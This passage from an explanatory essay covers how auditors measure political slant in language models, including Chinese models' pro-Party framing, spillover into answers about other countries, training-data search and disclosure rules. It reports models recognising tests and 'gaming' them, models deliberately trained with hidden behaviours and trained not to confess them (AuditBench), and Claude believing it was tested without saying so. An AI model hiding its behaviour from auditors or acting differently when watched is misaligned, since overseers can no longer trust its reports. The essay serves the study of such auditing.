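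Framing is also harder for people to judge. Three human experts labelled 200 of the trials. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.97 on refusals but only 0.39 on framing. Measured against the experts' majority verdict on framing, the main AI judge had a precision of 86% but a recall of only 44%. A rough correction for both errors is

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision / recall

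The judge flagged 10.9% of all answers, so the corrected figure is about 21%. The accuracy of that estimate is limited by the sample, which the researchers chose to cover every model and condition, and by the experts' inconsistent agreement with each other. Yang and colleagues sensibly put more weight on comparisons between conditions. Chinese prompts produced framing in 16.0% of trials and English prompts in 5.9%, and the rate was higher for Chinese prompts in every model. The difference between Chinese and other models was less certain, because its size depended on the judge and, with only nine models, it wasn't statistically significant.

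### Why auditors ask about other countries

A model that defends the Chinese government's record may defend every government's record, because it learned a diplomatic tone or learned to avoid giving offence. To rule this out, an auditor has to ask the same question about other countries and compare the answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also sets the same request in a fictional place, about which the model can't have learned any political opinions. The Chinese models in that study were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional setting.

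The same experiments show that a scale from "anti-government" to "pro-government" can miss what a model has learned. The models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. They seem to have learned to avoid helping people organise, which is different from learning to favour the Party, and an auditor who asked only for opinions would not find this.

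However, political alignment may also affect the controls. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, describes a test in which four Chinese models answered the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then turned to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. On sensitive topics, Kimi did this in about one answer in three and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four, whatever the country's relations with China. Questions about food and geography caused no trouble unless they concerned Taiwan. Aleph Alpha saw similar behavior when Qwen 3.6 ended an answer about American censorship by defending China's management of the internet.

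This spillover makes it unreliable to measure slant by subtracting the control rate from the China rate. Suppose two models each repeat the Party's position in 60% of their answers about China, but the first never does so in answers about other countries and the second does so in 30% of them. The gaps are 60 and 30 points, so the second model looks half as slanted even though its slant extends well beyond China. Auditors should report both rates as well as the gap. They should also check what kind of slant the control answers show, because praising Australia's government is different from answering a question about Australia by praising China's.

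The CEIAS results have limits. Claude did the scoring, each model got each question only once per language, and the models ran through OpenRouter, which passes requests to several providers. Some of those providers may add hidden instructions. The test therefore shows what a customer might receive, but can't show whether the behaviour came from training.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's outputs are weaker evidence of its values when it recognises that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. When Vals AI forced models to answer its political questions with a yes or no, the results changed,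 sometimes substantially, and more of the models reasoned about which response the test expected.

If a model conceals a preference when it answers questions, an auditor with access to its parameters might still find traces of it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how much this access helps. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a geopolitical power. Some models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described a model with that behaviour. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess to their hidden behaviours.

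An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its secret. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
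| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools prompted the model outside its usual role as an assistant, an approach that also worked on censored Chinese models. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Sometimes a tool found a good clue, but the agent ignored it or couldn't separate it from the noise.

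Plain-text continuation exposed more than 80% of the secrets that models had learned from documents, but gave much smaller gains on those learned from conversations. Values absorbed from a corpus of *People's Daily* articles may be harder to find than the secrets learned from documents. The invented documents described the model's secret outright, so the model could repeat the description. The *People's Daily* articles never mention Qwen, so a model that learned its values from them would have no such description to repeat, and an auditor would have to infer the values from many individual judgements.

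Newer tools are designed to translate internal activity directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a short text, and the second receives only that text and reconstructs the numbers. Both are rewarded more for closer reconstructions, so the text has to carry information about what the model was representing. The procedure doesn't directly reward text for being true or even readable, but in the researchers' tests the explanations became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

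AI agents that used this tool could also uncover a deliberately misaligned model's problem without access to its training data. This matters because outside auditors rarely have that access. Auditing is easier with the data, since someone who can search the text that trained the problem into the model may only need to notice what a few thousand documents have in common.

Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much of its effort into this kind of work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for an auditor to read. Anthropic already runs monitors developed from translation tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. The tools are also limited in auditing the effects of censored training data because they can translate only what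 the model represents, and a model that never read a sympathetic account of a protest has no suppressed sympathy to find.

### Searching the training data

Where the training data is public, an auditor can search it for text that an answer may have drawn on. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest passages in an answer that occur word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. If an OLMo model repeated a slogan about "national conditions", the user could see within seconds where the slogan appears in that data.

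A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have written the same sentence without it. The method also works best for set phrases, since a model can absorb the view that strikes are a nuisance from thousands of articles and express it in words that none of them used. Waight and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with a collection of known state media, rather than a model's answers, and matching it against a training corpus.

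Even with the training records, it is hard to identify the cause of a slant. Aleph Alpha found the Party's position in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha links this to about 3,500 training records generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million. So few records could plausibly matter if they were nearly the only ones about Chinese politics, but the slant could also have come from the pretraining data. Jarvis AI rightly treats the link as Aleph Alpha's interpretation. Retraining the model without those records would test it properly.

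For most commercial models, outsiders have only what the developer discloses. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most text, any licensed, user-generated or synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why.

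Neither rule would reliably reveal an omission. Suppose a developer collects every page of a large Chinese-language newspaper and deletes those that mention the 1989 killings. The newspaper's domain would still appear in the European summary. In California, the developer would have to say that it had cleaned the data, but might describe the purpose as improving quality and safety. A developer whose pages had already been censored in China would have no deletions to report under either rule.

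Publishing the filter itself would help more. If developers released the keyword list, the classifier and the number of documents each removed, an outsider could run the same filter on another corpus and read what it discards. Safety teams might object that this would show people what to look for. Some companies disclose far less. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no specific account of the data used to train the base model of Pharia, which Aleph Alpha released in 2024.

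### Finding what isn't there

An auditor can find an included document by searching for it, but a search that returns nothing is hard to interpret. To conclude that something is missing, the auditor needs a reference corpus that shows how much to expect. If a share *r* of the reference documents concern the subject and the training corpus has *N* documents, then the expected number is *rN*, and the share that survives is

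documents found / (r × N)

To use invented numbers, suppose 40 documents per million in the reference corpus discuss the killings in Beijing. A training corpus of 200 million documents should then contain about 8,000. If it contains 80, it has only 1% of the expected documents.

The shortfall might have an innocent cause, such as a corpus with little news in it, and a comparison with another event can help check for one. If the corpus also has only half the expected number of documents about the fall of the Berlin Wall, which happened in the same year, then a general shortage of such history explains a factor of two, but not the remaining factor of 50.

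All of this depends on the reference corpus. The Chinese text in Common Crawl, the obvious choice, comes largely from pages that had to comply with Chinese law, so a training corpus with the same gaps would look complete by comparison. An auditor could use text from Taiwan and Hong Kong or translations from English, but those writers also discuss different subjects for reasons unrelated to censorship, as with the two encyclopedias that Yang and Roberts compared. An audit of values also requires deciding what share of the documents about a protest should be sympathetic to the protesters, as well as counting them.

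### What would an unbiased corpus look like?

Yang and Roberts raised this question about word embeddings, and it applies to every audit of values. Sometimes a documented fact can serve as the baseline. An answer that denies the killings in Beijing, for instance, is wrong from any political standpoint. But facts don't settle whether order matters more than the right to protest, so an audit of a model's position on that needs a different baseline.

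Some auditors look for pluralism and ask whether an answer presents the main positions fairly. Aleph Alpha's category of balanced answers is based on roughly this standard. But somebody has to decide which positions deserve a place. An answer that gives equal space to the victims' families and to the government's denials may look balanced while making an established fact seem doubtful. Yang and colleagues instructed their judges to flag such an answer if it passed on the official story, however balanced it sounded, so the same answer could pass a test for balance and fail one for state influence.

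Other audits compare models with one another, which avoids having to define neutrality. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* uses a Mistral model as its "unbiased" control. Its judge is closely related to gpt-oss-20b, the model that scored as least biased, and the post acknowledges this connection. A comparison like this can show that one model is more favourable to China than another, but not which is closer to a fair view. It also can't detect a slant that all the models share, which is a real possibility when they are trained on much the same web pages.

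A benchmark's stated standard can openly favor one side. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, wrote a benchmark that a model passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan). Any answer containing the phrase "One China principle" fails automatically, even if it correctly explains Beijing's claim in Beijing's own words. Official priorities can shape a Chinese test just as easily. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) points out that CMMLU, a test of knowledge about China, covers literature and traffic rules but also has a section on "security study", with questions about China's armaments and American military strategy. Readers need to know how each test defines success to interpret a high score on it.

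Without a neutral standard, auditors can still publish the questions, the raw answers, the judge's instructions and the comparison they chose, and let readers apply their own standards. Vals AI does a little of this when it lets readers decide how to count refusals. But few people who use a chatbot for a school essay will read an audit, and a government choosing one model to buy needs more than a collection of answers. The auditor's choice of questions also favours some concerns over others. Still, disclosure improves the other approaches, because readers can dispute a baseline only if the auditor has named it.

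### Western models and the order on "woke AI"

Western models need the same scrutiny, and most audits of their politics, several of which Ko reviews, have found that they lean left. Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT political questionnaires, including a German voting guide, and found pro-environmental and left-libertarian views. Another team compared models' choices with real votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. Researchers at Stanford found that both Republican and Democratic users perceive a left-leaning slant.

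These studies agree on the direction of the lean but measure it from different baselines. A model whose views match the centre of the Norwegian parliament might look left-wing in Washington. Peng and colleagues, whom Ko also cites, tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found that most lean left or centre-left. If that is right, comparing an American model with its competitors would hide much of the lean.

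The source of a lean is also uncertain. It might come from who writes on the web, from quality filters that select some publications over others, from the people who rate answers, or from a developer's deliberate choice. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary example answers could shift a model's stance on immigration even though nobody had chosen them for their politics. A measured lean is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it.

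In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. The order applies only to what the government buys, not to what companies offer the public, so it is much narrower than China's rules.

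As an audit standard, the order has the same gaps as many of the studies above. It doesn't specify how many answers establish a tendency or define the neutral position from which a model would deviate. It names a dogma of the left and none of the right, which suggests that the government is more concerned about deviations to the left. A company that trained its model to disparage diversity programmes would arguably break the neutrality principle too, but the text offers an auditor little help in showing this.

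The order is more specific about the source, telling developers not to *intentionally* encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A partisan lean that a model picked up by accident from web pages would seem to fall outside that rule, even if it were larger than a deliberate one. The order also lets vendors meet its transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the model's standing instructions, specifications and evaluations. Those documents can show what a company meant to do in post-training, but they need not mention what its pretraining corpus contained or lacked.
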